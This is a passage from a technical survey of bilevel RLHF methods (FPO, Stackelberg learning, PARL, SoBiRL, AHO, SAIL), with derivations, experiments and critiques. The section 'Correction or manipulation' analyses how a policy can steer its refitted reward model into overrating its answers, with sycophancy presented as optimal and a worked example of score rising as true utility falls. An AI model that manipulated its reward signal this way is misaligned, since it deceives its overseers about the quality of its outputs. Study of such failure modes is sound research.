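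The second experiment used ten coordinates and a neural reward model with two hidden layers of 32 units. A buffer that kept only the latest 50 examples represented how engineers handle data. Over 4,000 rounds, ordinary training approached the ideal and then drifted away from it, while FPO, which again had access to U, converged. This pattern held across five random seeds.

With the ordinary method, widening the hidden layers to 256 units largely eliminated the collapse, as one would expect if the steering term matters only when the reward model cannot fit the true utility. Enlarging the buffer from 1 to 500 examples did not help consistently, but keeping every example collected brought training close to the optimum. An engineer could try widening the layers and keeping all the examples before changing the policy's objective, and neither requires knowing the true utility.

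Gauthier and colleagues also checked their derivation's assumption that the reward model's loss is strongly convex. Such a loss curves upwards in every direction, so it has one minimum and an invertible Hessian. The assumption failed throughout the neural experiment, where the Hessian had a negative eigenvalue at all 81 checkpoints they examined, the lowest being −10.2. Corrections computed with and without the inverse Hessian still pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956, which is some support for replacing the Hessian with the identity. The theory has less support, because where the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue, the reward model is not at a minimum and the formula with H⁻¹ no longer describes how a best response changes.

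### The Llama experiment

In the language test, the policy was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, trained for 500 rounds with one prompt per round. In each round, the policy wrote eight candidate answers of up to 32 tokens and was fine-tuned on the one with the highest score. The ordinary method scored candidates by the learned reward alone, while the FPO versions added a correction. The reward model was a smaller DeBERTa network. After each round, only its last layer was updated, using a comparison between the selected answer and a reference answer.

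A frozen copy of the same Llama model supplied the preferences, based on the probability it assigned to each answer. Qwen3.5-9B then judged the trained models' answers to the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. No people took part in either step.

| Comparison | Wins for the first | Wins for the second | Ties | First's share of decided cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
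| Relaxed FPO against ordinary RLHF | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO against ordinary RLHF | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| Relaxed FPO against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The relaxed version has the large advantage, but it queried the preference oracle about all eight candidates before choosing one, whereas the ordinary method queried it only about the answer it had already chosen. Caution may also explain some of the wins, since the judge was instructed to penalise confident falsehoods. On five of the paper's ten sample questions, the relaxed model declined to answer or replied that it had no information. One of those questions asked it to complete the name of the United Arab Emirates.

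Comparing lookahead FPO with ordinary RLHF is the fairer test, because neither used the oracle to choose. The lookahead correction got the direction of the reward model's error right about 93% of the time and changed the selected answer in 45% of rounds. The benefit was small, with a one-sided p-value of 0.029 (0.057 two-sided), and it comes from a single training run of each method. All three models scored about 49% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, so there was no sign of a loss of general ability. The experiment ran on a laptop in about ten hours, and Gauthier and colleagues present it as a proof of concept.

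### Correction or manipulation

The leader's objective is the score from the refitted reward model, which the policy can raise either by giving better responses or by steering the reward model into overrating the responses it gives. Gauthier and colleagues describe the optimal foresighted policy as "naturally self-correcting", but they also note that a response earns a bonus if producing it pushes the reward model towards overestimating it. In the appendix, they explain sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, as an optimal strategy for a policy with this kind of influence.

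When the reward model is fitted to individual ratings by squared error, with no regulariser and a free constant term, the policy cannot gain by manipulating it. At the best fit, the reward model's errors average to zero over the policy's responses, whatever the policy is. The average learned reward therefore equals the average true utility, so the leader maximises the true KL-regularised objective even if the learned reward is wrong for many individual responses. The single-number reward model was the simplest example. This argument does not appear in the paper, but it is probably the best reason for letting the policy lead.

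The argument does not carry over to comparisons, because they cannot determine a constant. An original calculation with two equally common prompts, each with a short and a long answer, shows what can happen instead. Annotators prefer the long answer 80% of the time on the first prompt and 40% of the time on the second. The reward model cannot tell the prompts apart, so on both it scores the long answer φ higher than the short one. The reference policy chooses each answer half the time, both compared responses come from the current policy, and β = 1. The objectives below measure rewards relative to the reference policy's average, so the reference policy scores zero.

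| Policy | Long answers, prompt 1 | Long answers, prompt 2 | Objective under the refitted reward | Objective under the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Alternating RLHF | 60% | 60% | 0.020 | 0.029 |
| Policy as leader | 80% | 100% | 0.112 | −0.336 |
| Best for annotators | 80% | 40% | −0.082 | 0.122 |

The leader does best by always giving the long answer on the second prompt. Annotators then never compare long with short there, so all the informative comparisons come from the first prompt, and φ rises from 0.41 to 1.39. The learned score is more than five times that of alternating RLHF, but the true objective is worse than with no policy training. Small gradient steps from the reference policy would stop at a less extreme solution, with 59% long answers on the first prompt and 63% on the second. Both percentages are worse than under alternating RLHF.

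How engineers collect comparisons affects how far this manipulation can go. Gauthier and colleagues pair each response from the policy with one from the reference policy. That would block the manipulation in this example, because half of all pairs would contain one long and one short answer whatever the policy did. If the reference policy nearly always gave long answers on the second prompt, the leader could still make the unfavourable comparisons rarer, but not eliminate them.

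The paper does not prove that the foresighted optimum is better aligned than the point alternating RLHF reaches. Its proof about the linear reward model covers only the alternating process. Its experiments support the relaxed and lookahead corrections, which are designed to oppose errors, but do not show what a policy would do if it followed the exact steering term.

### Two policies and no reward model

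Manipulating a reward model is possible only if there is one to refit. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, keep the sequential game but make both players policies. The leader π answers the prompt. The follower ω sees the prompt and the leader's answer and tries to write something that people would prefer. A fixed preference function p(y ≻ y' | x), which gives the probability that people prefer y to y', decides the outcome:

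maximise over π, minimise over ω: E[ p(y ≻ y' | x) + τ_F · KL( ω ‖ ω_ref ) ] − τ_L · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

The weights τ_F and τ_L set the strength of the KL terms for the follower and the leader, as β does in RLHF. In Conitzer's game, the leader gained by committing to a probability distribution because the follower saw only the distribution. Here, the follower sees the leader's actual answer, so the leader gains nothing by randomising. Without the KL terms, there is always a solution in which neither player randomises.

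The follower's problem has the same form as ordinary KL-regularised training, with the chance of beating the leader's answer as the reward. Its best response is therefore

ω*(y'|x,y) = ω_ref(y'|x,y) · exp( p(y' ≻ y | x)/τ_F ) / Z(x,y)

In the running example, with τ_F = 0.1 and a reference follower that chooses A and B equally often, the follower answers A 95% of the time whichever answer it sees.

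Pásztor and colleagues then derive the leader's policy by using its win rate against this follower as the reward. Their derivation drops the follower's KL penalty, although the size of the penalty depends on the leader's answer. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) solves a general class of such games with the penalty included. The solution is unique with or without the penalty.

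Pásztor and colleagues approximate the solution with StackelbergGDA, an algorithm that updates both policies at once. The leader is updated by gradient ascent on the objective and the follower by gradient descent with a larger step size, so that the follower stays close to its best response while the leader changes slowly. For policies stored as tables of probabilities, the average of the successive policies converges to the solution, but this guarantee does not extend to neural networks. In practice, one network plays both roles, acting as the follower when it is prompted to improve the previous answer.

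### Preferences that go in a circle

Formulations without a reward model can also handle preferences that no reward can represent. Suppose a third of annotators rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A reward model has to rank one answer highest, and which one depends on the pairs in its training data. If the players move simultaneously, in equilibrium each player chooses each answer a third of the time.

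In the sequential game, the follower replies to A with C, to B with A and to C with B. The leader chooses the answer that loses to the follower's reply by the smallest margin. If one group of annotators is larger than each of the others, that answer is the group's favourite. If the groups are equal in size, the leader is indifferent among the three answers.

Pásztor and colleagues argue that this helps a user who keeps asking for another answer. Suppose she belongs to the first group and wants A. Three independent draws from the simultaneous equilibrium include A 70% of the time. If the leader answers first and the follower then replies to each answer in turn, three answers always include A. In this example, though, three random draws without repeats would also always include A.

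The first experiments used Qwen2.5-0.5B and a preference model trained on human ratings for five qualities, such as helpfulness and verbosity. The leader's answers beat those of an RLHF baseline 61% of the time and tied with those of a method based on the simultaneous game. The follower's revisions, which had the advantage of being second attempts, beat the same two baselines 66% and 59% of the time, and beat the leader's own answers 60.5% of the time. The follower also improved answers from models it had not trained with. A preference model gave all these scores, so people might not agree with them.

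A larger test started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had been through supervised fine-tuning only. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares answers and the score corrects for length, the starting model won 8.8% of comparisons, the leader 35.0% and the follower 44.6%. A DPO model trained from the same starting point on the same prompts won 33.4%. But on IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys explicit instructions, the follower scored 61.9%, below the starting model's 67.5%, while the leader scored 71.7% and the DPO model 75.2%.

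The preference function is still a weak point, because both policies optimise against it and nobody refits it. Formenti and colleagues use the same kind of game to look for its errors. They train five preference models on separate data and reward the follower for writing answers that make the five disagree, while the leader tries to write answers they will agree on. After training, 33.7% of the pairs reached a level of disagreement that only 10% had reached before. The share of all pairs that reached this level and also reversed a synthetic judge's preference rose from 4.4% to 9.6%.

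This increases the number of errors found per generated pair, but labels usually cost more than generation. About 30% of the high-disagreement pairs were errors after training, compared with roughly 44% before, so each label would have found fewer errors. Formenti and colleagues have not yet tested whether retraining the preference models on the pairs they find makes the models more reliable.

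## Solving the two-level problem directly

One can tackle the two-level problem directly by computing the hypergradient of the leader's objective and using it for gradient descent. The single-level reductions are mostly ways to avoid this calculation. When the reward model is the leader, each step requires a near-optimal policy for the current reward and an estimate of how that policy would change if the reward changed.

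### Deriving the hypergradient

Let J(θ,φ) be the follower's KL-regularised objective, θ*(φ) the policy parameters that maximise it, π* the resulting policy, and ℓ the Bradley-Terry log-loss on one labelled pair of responses. The leader minimises G(φ), the average of ℓ over pairs y₁, y₂ that π* generates. Changing φ alters the loss on each pair and also the probability that each pair appears, so the gradient has two parts:

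∇G(φ) = E[ ∇_φ ℓ ] + E[ ℓ · ∇_φ( log π*(y₁|x) + log π*(y₂|x) ) ]

The first part is the direct term, which engineers already use when they refit the reward model in alternating RLHF. The second is the sampling term, which PARL includes because the policy generates the pairs. The sampling term uses the identity ∇p = p · ∇log p, which turns the derivative of a probability into an average over samples.

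To compute the sampling term, the engineer needs dθ*/dφ. As with the steering term, implicit differentiation supplies it, this time from the condition that ∇_θ J stays zero at the follower's optimum as φ changes:

M + H · dθ*/dφ = 0, so dθ*/dφ = −H⁻¹M

Here H is the Hessian of J with respect to θ, and M is the mixed second derivative, which measures how much a change in φ shifts the policy gradient. The full hypergradient is therefore

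∇G(φ) = E[ ∇_φ ℓ ] − Mᵀ H⁻¹ E[ ℓ · ∇_θ( log π_θ(y₁|x) + log π_θ(y₂|x) ) ]

In the running example, let the policy answer A with probability σ(θ) and let φ be the reward gap. At the true gap of ln 4, M is 0.16 and H is −0.16, so θ* moves one for one with φ. The direct term is zero because the reward model predicts the mixed pairs correctly. The sampling term is 0.037, so a gradient step lowers the gap. The two terms cancel at a gap of about 0.95, which is the distorted optimum found earlier.

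### The cost of the inverse Hessian

A model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with 10¹⁸ entries, which would take up two million terabytes at two bytes each. Even for a robot-control policy with 2.6 million parameters, Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity*, count about 7 × 10¹² entries, far more than their 11-gigabyte graphics card could hold.

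Engineers do not have to store the matrix. Automatic differentiation gives the product of H with any vector v for a few times the cost of an ordinary gradient, and an iterative method can build H⁻¹v from a series of such products. One such method is the Neumann series:

(−H)⁻¹v = v + (I + H)v + (I + H)²v + …

This version converges when the eigenvalues of −H lie between 0 and 2, but it converges slowly when the policy is confident, because the objective is then flat. In the running example, where −H is 0.16, the series needs 27 terms to get within 1% of the answer. If the policy answered A 99% of the time, −H would be 0.0099 and the series would need 463 terms.

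Each product is also an average over sampled responses, so it is noisy. Because the formula holds only at the follower's optimum, the engineer has to retrain the policy after every change to φ before computing the next inverse.

### PARL's algorithm

A-PARL, an algorithm by Chakraborty and colleagues, has two nested loops. The inner loop takes K policy-gradient steps on the current reward. The outer loop treats the resulting policy as if it were optimal, evaluates the hypergradient at that policy, and takes one step on the reward parameters.

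After T reward updates, the average squared norm of the hypergradient is provably at most a constant divided by T. In the proof, the number of policy-gradient steps per reward update, K, grows by one with each update, so 1,000 reward updates would take about 500,000 policy-gradient steps. The abstract calls this result a sample complexity, but the proof assumes exact gradients and Hessians and does not count samples. A small hypergradient means only that small changes to the reward no longer help much, so the guarantee does not rule out a poor local optimum.

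The proof assumes that J satisfies the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, under which the gradient can be small only where the objective is close to its best value. It also assumes that the eigenvalues of the Hessian stay away from zero. Yang, Gao and Yuan (2025) object in *Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via the Development of Hyper-gradient without Lower-Level Convexity* that, for reinforcement learning, researchers have established only a weaker form of the PL condition, whose constant is not uniform. The running example shows the difficulty if we drop the KL penalty, which PARL's general lower level does not include. The best policy then always answers A, so θ* is infinite and H tends to zero, which has no inverse.

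Chakraborty and colleagues' formula for the policy's Hessian also contains an error. Differentiating an average over π_θ twice gives one term with the second derivative of log π_θ and another with the outer product of its first derivative, but their formula omits the outer-product term. As a result, adding 5 to every reward would change the formula's output, although it cannot change the curvature of J in θ. Their experiments used automatic-differentiation libraries and first-order approximations, so the error may not have affected the results.

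### PARL's control experiments

Chakraborty and colleagues tested A-PARL on three simulated robotics tasks: walking on two legs, from the DeepMind Control Suite, and opening a door and pressing a button with a robot arm, both from Meta-World. Simulated teachers compared trajectories using each task's true reward, with some randomness, short-sightedness and mistakes added. The baselines were PEBBLE, an alternating method that relabels old experience with the latest reward, and PEBBLE with SURF, which adds data augmentation and pseudo-labels. An agent trained on the true reward served as an upper reference.

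Averaged over five random seeds, A-PARL's performance came close to this reference agent's, and it needed up to 63% fewer samples than existing methods. After 500,000 steps in the door task, its policy opened the door, while PEBBLE's got stuck.

PEBBLE used the same hyperparameters, so the comparison gives some evidence on whether accounting for the policy's effect on the data helps. However, Chakraborty and colleagues do not specify which first-order approximations they used, and they do not report running their own code with only the sampling term removed. They also limited SURF's data augmentation and acknowledge that more augmentation could significantly improve its performance.

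### Differentiating the optimal policy in closed form

With a KL penalty, the inverse Hessian is unnecessary, because the follower's best response has a formula. It is a Boltzmann distribution, in which probabilities are proportional to the exponential of a score, here weighted by the reference policy. Taking logarithms gives

log π*(y|x) = log π_ref(y|x) + r_φ(x,y)/β − log Z_φ(x)

The first term does not depend on φ. Since Z_φ(x) is the sum of π_ref · exp(r_φ/β) over responses, the derivative of log Z_φ(x) is the average of ∇_φ r_φ/β under π* itself. So

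∇_φ log π*(y|x) = (1/β) · ( ∇_φ r_φ(x,y) − E[ ∇_φ r_φ(x,y') ] ), with y' sampled from π*

Raising a reward parameter makes a response more likely if it raises that response's reward by more than the average increase under π*. In the running example, the derivative of log π*(A) at the true gap is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, which matches the calculation through H.

One can estimate the sampling term by sampling several responses to each prompt from the trained policy, computing the reward gradient at each, subtracting the average gradient, and weighting the result by the loss on the pair. This requires no second derivatives or gradients through the policy. One backward pass through the reward model is enough, because the losses enter only as fixed weights. The factor 1/β also multiplies the noise in the estimate, making it ten times larger at β = 0.1.

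The formula also shows the leader's incentive. If each response has its own reward parameter, the sampling term lowers the reward of any response whose comparisons have an above-average loss. In the running example at the true gap, pairs that include a given copy of A have an average loss of 0.655, against 0.631 for all pairs, because many of them compare A with itself. The leader therefore lowers A's reward, even though annotators prefer A.

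### Tasks with many steps

In games and robotics, an action affects later states as well as the immediate reward. Yang and colleagues extend the closed form to this case, using an entropy bonus with weight τ in place of the KL penalty. Let V*(s) be the highest achievable discounted total of reward and entropy bonus from state s, and let Q*(s,a) be the same total when the first action is a, excluding the entropy bonus for that choice. The optimal policy is exp((Q* − V*)/τ), so the derivative of its logarithm is (∇Q* − ∇V*)/τ.

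The remaining task is to find ∇V*. With discount factor γ and next state s', the best value satisfies

V*(s) = τ log Σ_a exp( ( r(s,a) + γ E[V*(s')] ) / τ )

Differentiating both sides gives

∇V*(s) = E[ ∇r(s,a) + γ ∇V*(s') ], with actions from π*

This is the usual recursion for a value function, with the reward gradient in place of the reward, so ∇V*(s) is the expected discounted sum of reward gradients along trajectories from s. We can estimate it from sampled trajectories. The recursion has a unique solution when γ < 1, so the argument does not require J to be concave in the policy. If we treat a whole response as one action and replace the entropy bonus with the KL penalty, Q* is the reward, V* is β log Z, and we recover the formula for language models.

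Yang and colleagues' algorithm, SoBiRL, aims to reduce the squared norm of the hypergradient, averaged over the updates, to ε. With exact expectations, this takes on the order of 1/ε reward updates. A version that works from samples needs about ε^(−1.5) updates and ε^(−3.5) samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. The proofs cover finite sets of states and actions and assume bounded, smooth rewards.

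The experiments used neural networks, which the proofs don't cover, on three Atari games and three simulated robots. The table compares SoBiRL with the alternating method of Christiano and colleagues and with HPGD, another hypergradient method. *Contextual Bilevel Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Alignment* (Thoma, Pásztor and colleagues, 2024) introduced HPGD, which works with followers that use a wide range of learning algorithms. Each method collected 3,000 pairs of trajectories, and all scores are averages over five seeds. The last column gives the score of an agent trained on the true reward.

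| Task | SoBiRL | Alternating RLHF | HPGD | Agent with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 8,460 | 6,125 | 7,504 | 9,780 |
| Seaquest | 747 | 562 | 728 | 891 |
| Space Invaders | 596 | 484 | 602 | 784 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,284 | 3,467 | 3,976 | 5,770 |
| Walker2d | 2,996 | 2,389 | 2,488 | 4,553 |
| Hopper | 2,812 | 2,456 | 2,803 | 2,208 |

SoBiRL beat alternating RLHF on every task, by 15% to 38%. Its advantage over HPGD was often smaller than the variation between seeds. On five of the six tasks, SoBiRL reached 66% to 86% of the score of the agent that had the true reward, though Yang and colleagues describe the two as on a par.

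On BeamRider, the alternating method's reward model predicted about 85% of preferences correctly, while SoBiRL's predicted about 54%, barely better than chance. Such low accuracy is strange for a method whose stated objective is to predict preferences. Yang and colleagues explain that the direct term fits the preferences and the sampling term searches for rewards that produce a better policy. The two policies may have produced pairs of different difficulty, but it is hard to argue that SoBiRL scored higher because it solved the two-level problem more accurately. The sampling term may have helped for some other reason, such as more varied behaviour during training.

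### Neural network policies and sample counts

A neural network may be unable to represent the exact Boltzmann policy. Saxena and colleagues allow for this by bounding how much the trained policy differs from the Boltzmann policy in its log-probabilities and in their derivatives with respect to the reward parameters. They then train two more networks, with a method like Q-learning, to predict the discounted sums of reward gradients. The resulting error in the hypergradient is proportional to the two bounds and disappears if the network can represent every Boltzmann policy.

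Their algorithm, AHO, needs on the order of 1/ε reward updates with batches of size 1/ε, or about 1/ε² samples in total, again ignoring logarithms. The ε bounds the average squared norm of the hypergradient, as in Yang's analysis, but only up to errors from the policy network and the value estimates, which more samples do not remove. Halving ε takes about 4 times as many samples, compared with about 11 times for Yang's rate. Halving the norm takes 16 times as many, because ε measures its square. The previous best rate for neural policies was about 1/ε³, for a penalty method by Gaur, Singh and colleagues (2025).

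Like PARL's, AHO's analysis assumes the PL condition for the follower. It drops PARL's requirement of a single best set of policy parameters, but still assumes that the Hessian is invertible at the optimum the algorithm tracks, even though AHO never computes the Hessian. A transformer violates this assumption because doubling an attention layer's query weights and halving its key weights leaves the policy unchanged, so J is flat in that direction and the Hessian is singular.

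Saxena and colleagues tested AHO on a simulated walker and a simulated cheetah, with 500 preference labels from a scripted teacher, 500,000 environment steps and five seeds. AHO earned more true reward than the penalty method on both tasks. They did not compare it with alternating RLHF or with AHO without the sampling term. They left out PARL because of the size of its Hessian, although Chakraborty and colleagues had used approximations to train a walker with network layers of the same width. They updated the reward model up to 200 times in a row between periods of policy training, so the procedure they tested was closer to alternation than to the algorithm in the proof, which retrains the policy after every reward update.

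*Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (Saxena and Aggarwal, 2026) avoids assumptions about the follower's optimum by differentiating the outcome of an actual training run. The method replaces each reward during training with a random value that has the same mean. For example, if rewards lie between −1 and 1, a reward of 0.5 becomes +2 with probability 0.625 and −2 with probability 0.375. The reward parameters then affect training only through these probabilities, so the identity ∇p = p · ∇log p gives an unbiased gradient without differentiating any training step. The paper's guarantee covers policies under safety or resource constraints. It requires about ε^(−8) samples for accuracy ε at both levels, so halving ε multiplies the number of samples by 256.

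### Use with language models

Chakraborty, Yang, Saxena and their colleagues ran their experiments on games and simulated robots, not on language models. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) probably does apply a method of this kind to language models, since its full title ends "with Applications to LLM Fine-Tuning".

The closed form removes the Hessian, but each reward update still requires new human judgements and more reinforcement learning, which can start from the previous policy. If all the unknown constants in AHO's bound were 1, reaching ε = 0.01 would take 100 reward updates with 100 labelled pairs each, or 10,000 pairs in total. Labelling that many pairs costs almost nothing with a scripted teacher but much more with human annotators.

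## Removing the lower level by writing the reward in terms of the policy

The closed-form hypergradient still leaves an inner loop, because each change to the reward requires retraining the policy. SAIL (Ding et al.) starts from the problem with the reward model as leader and removes this loop by rewriting the reward as a function of the policy, then optimising over the policy alone.

### From two levels to one

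The starting problem is the two-level log-loss stated earlier, in which the leader chooses r to predict annotators' choices between responses drawn from π*_r, the optimal policy for r. Here r may be any function of a prompt and a response. As in DPO, r(x,y) equals β log( π*_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) plus β log Z_r(x), and the second term cancels from the difference that the log-loss uses:

r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) = β log( π*_r(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π*_r(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) )

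After this substitution, the upper-level loss depends on r only through π*_r, which determines both the predictions and the pairs. We can therefore search over policies instead of rewards, provided that the search covers the same ground. It does, because any policy π that gives positive probability to the same responses as π_ref is optimal for at least one reward, namely β log(π/π_ref). Writing the policy as a network π_θ gives the single-level problem:

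maximise over θ: J(θ) = E[ F_θ(x,y_w,y_l) ], with both responses drawn from π_θ
where F_θ(x,y_w,y_l) = log σ( β log( π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

F_θ is the log-likelihood that DPO maximises. The constraint disappears because every π_θ is the optimal policy for the reward it implies. After training, an engineer can compute that reward as β log(π_θ/π_ref).

The hypergradient methods use the same formula to write the policy in terms of the reward, but they must train that policy before they can sample responses from it. SAIL keeps the policy as the variable, so it can sample responses from it immediately.

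### The same loss on different data

Offline DPO, ordinary online DPO and SAIL all use F_θ. They differ in where the pairs come from and in whether the gradient accounts for their source. The last column gives the probability of answer A that each method converges to in the running example when training starts from the 50/50 reference policy.

| Method | Source of the pairs | Gradient through the sampling | Final probability of A |
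|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | A fixed dataset | None, since the data do not change | 0.80 |
| Online DPO | The current policy | Omitted | 0.80 |
| SAIL | The current policy | Included | 0.72 |

Online DPO is the single-level counterpart of alternating RLHF. It improves the policy on the latest preference pairs as if they were fixed, so it settles at what Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a performatively stable point. SAIL instead optimizes for what they call the performatively optimal point, and it has the same biased optimum as the two-level log-loss.

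Ding and colleagues' paper contains no convergence proof, although they list among their contributions a procedure that "converges to ground truth with provable guarantees". In the running example, even exact optimisation would not reach the true reward.

### Deriving the gradient

The probability of a labelled pair is the product of the probability of the prompt, the probabilities π_θ(y₁|x) and π_θ(y₂|x) of the two responses, and the probability of the annotator's choice. Only the two response probabilities depend on θ. Applying the product rule, together with the identity ∇p = p · ∇log p, gives

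∇J(θ) = E[ ∇F_θ ] + E[ F_θ · ( ∇log π_θ(y_w|x) + ∇log π_θ(y_l|x) ) ]

The first expectation is the DPO term, which moves the probabilities of the two responses in opposite directions. The second is the sampling term, which moves them in the same direction, making a pair more common if its log-likelihood is above average and less common if it is below.

The June 2024 version of SAIL misprints the sampling term, giving the gradient for the winning response twice and omitting the gradient for the losing one. In the running example at q = 0.8, where q is the probability of A, the misprinted expression equals +0.055, so implementing it as written would push the policy towards A, while the correct expression pushes it away from A.

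The demonstration code in the paper's appendix has a different problem. It divides F_θ by the log-probability of the response, apparently treating the log-probability as the probability. F_θ and the log-probability are both negative, so the result has the wrong sign, and gradient descent then raises the probability of both responses in every pair. If the experiments used the same code, they did not test the gradient derived above.

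### The sampling term in the running example

At q = 0.8 and β = 1, the policy predicts annotators' preferences correctly, so the DPO term, differentiated with respect to q, is zero:

2q(1−q) · [ 0.8/q − 0.2/(1−q) ] = 0.32 · (1 − 1) = 0

For the sampling term, the derivative of log π is 1/q = 1.25 for each A and −1/(1−q) = −5 for each B.

| Pair | Probability | Average F | Sum of the derivatives | Product |
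|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and A | 0.64 | −0.693 | 2.50 | −1.11 |
| A and B | 0.32 | −0.500 | −3.75 | 0.60 |
| B and B | 0.04 | −0.693 | −10.00 | 0.28 |

The products sum to −0.23. At the policy that matches annotators' preferences exactly, the sampling term is therefore the whole gradient, and it moves the policy towards 50/50. The derivative with respect to the log-odds of A is −0.23 · 0.16 = −0.037. The hypergradient of the loss at the same point was 0.037, so the two methods agree, as expected, since one is a change of variables of the other.

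The sampling term is zero at the start of training, when π_θ equals π_ref. Every log-ratio is then zero, so F_θ is −ln 2 for every pair. The sampling term averages this constant times ∇log π_θ over the policy's own responses, and the result is zero because ∇log π_θ itself averages to zero over those responses. SAIL's first step is therefore the same as online DPO's on average, and the two methods diverge only as the policy moves away from the reference.

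### Does the term encourage diverse responses?

Ding and colleagues interpret the sampling term as encouraging exploration. They argue that F_θ is largest when the policy generates winning and losing responses that are "as diverse as possible". The running example seems to support this, since the term moves the policy from 80% A towards an even split.

As with the two-level log-loss, much of this effect comes from pairs of identical responses, which are rare when responses are long. Among different responses, the term favours variety in implied reward, because F_θ is high when the chosen response's implied reward is far above the rejected one's, however similar the two are in wording or content.

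The earlier three-response example shows the two effects separately. Under the true reward, the policy answers A, B and C with probabilities 76%, 19% and 5%, and the DPO term is again zero. If the engineer averages over all pairs, the sampling term lowers the probability of A and raises those of B and C. If she averages only over pairs of distinct responses, the sampling term's derivatives with respect to the three logits (the log-weights before normalisation) are +0.003 for A, −0.043 for B and +0.040 for C. This makes the second-best response rarer and the worst more common, which is the distortion found earlier.

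The sampling term also explores inefficiently. To gain information, a learner should compare responses when it is unsure which one annotators will choose. When the policy's predictions are accurate, the average of F_θ on a pair is minus the entropy of the annotators' choice, so among distinct responses the term favours pairs for which that choice is most predictable. The claim about diversity is correct for repeated answers, but it does not describe the term's effect on the rest of the distribution.

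### The algorithm

For pairwise comparisons, the single-level method consists of these steps:

1. Initialise π_θ as a copy of the reference policy, keep the reference policy frozen, and fix β.
2. Draw a batch of prompts and sample two responses to each, independently, from the current π_θ.
3. Ask annotators which response they prefer, and label the pair y_w and y_l.
4. Compute the log-probability of each response under π_θ and π_ref, and from these compute F_θ.
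5. Differentiate F_θ with the pair held fixed. This gives the DPO term.
6. Treat F_θ + ln 2 as a fixed number and multiply it by the gradient of log π_θ(y_w|x) + log π_θ(y_l|x). This gives the sampling term.
7. Average the sum of the two terms over the batch, take a gradient ascent step in θ, and return to step 2 with new pairs.

Adding ln 2 in step 6 is optional. It leaves the average unchanged, for the same reason that the sampling term is zero at the start, but removes the noise from pairs of identical responses. Omitting step 6 gives online DPO. No step requires a reward model, a second derivative or a policy trained to convergence, but step 3 requires new labels for every batch.

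### Losing convexity

The sampling term also affects convexity. For log-linear policies, in which π_θ(y|x) is proportional to exp(θᵀψ(x,y)) for fixed features ψ, the offline DPO loss is convex in θ. In *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models*, Li, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026) add a penalty to the SAIL loss and show by counterexample that drawing the pairs from the current policy can make this penalty non-convex.

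In the running example, the SAIL loss is non-convex, with a peak at q = 0.14. From any point below the peak, exact gradient descent leads towards always answering B, which annotators reject 80% of the time. The loss falls because the policy stops generating A, and so no longer produces the comparisons it predicts badly. Online DPO would return to q = 0.8 from the same starting point. Training normally starts at the reference policy, which here is well above the peak.

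Li and colleagues also prove a convergence result that covers the SAIL loss without their penalty. Their algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε² labelled comparisons to bring the expected squared gradient of a smoothed version of the objective below ε. The proof assumes log-linear policies, a finite set of responses and a smooth SAIL loss. It guarantees only an approximately stationary point, which can still be a poor policy.

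### When the reduction is exact

The reduction depends on several premises, and each can fail in practice.

The formula for r requires the policy to be the exact optimum for that reward. Suppose a separate reward model has a gap of ln 4 = 1.39 in the running example, but training stops when the policy answers A 70% of the time. The policy's log-ratios then imply a gap of ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 instead of 1.39. SAIL has no separate reward model, so it cannot develop this mismatch, but its solution describes a two-stage pipeline only if that pipeline trains its policies to the optimum.

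The network must also be able to represent the optimal policy for every reward. Suppose there are two equally common prompts, with reward gaps of ln 4 and 0 between answers A and B, and the network must give A the same probability on both. With β = 1 and a 50/50 reference policy, its best policy answers A two thirds of the time. The formula then gives a reward gap of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 on both prompts, which is wrong for each.

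The opposite mismatch can arise if the original problem restricts the reward model, for instance to scores based on length. A flexible policy can imply rewards outside that family, in which case SAIL solves a less restricted problem than the original. For log-linear policies, the implied reward is β(θ − θ_ref)ᵀψ(x,y) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, so searching over these policies is the same as searching over rewards that are linear in the same features.

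If the reference policy gives a response zero probability, so does every optimal policy, and the response's reward cannot be recovered. This is not a problem for SAIL as long as π_θ also never generates the response, because the response then never appears in a comparison. If π_θ does generate it, the log-ratio is infinite. Language models avoid this problem in principle because they give every token some probability. But sampling methods that discard unlikely tokens reintroduce zeros, and the pairs then no longer come from π_θ itself.

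Both β and the reference policy must stay fixed, because the same policy implies a different reward when either changes. Halving β halves every implied reward gap. Some engineers replace the reference policy with the latest policy after each round. In the running example, replacing it at q = 0.8 resets the implied gap to zero, although annotators still prefer A 80% of the time. Online DPO then raises the probability of A to 94%, and to 98% after another replacement. As the replacements continue, the policy approaches always answering A, because no KL penalty holds it near the original reference.

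Ding and colleagues list their reliance on the Bradley-Terry model as a limitation. The algebra only requires the loss to depend on differences in reward, so it still holds when annotators don't follow the model, but the solution may then make little sense. In the earlier example of circular preferences, two thirds of annotators prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. With β = 1 and a reference policy that chooses each answer a third of the time, staying at the reference gives a loss of 0.693. A policy that almost never answers C, and answers A twice as often as B, brings the loss close to 0.668. By symmetry, dropping A or B instead could give the same loss, so the annotators' preferences don't justify dropping C.

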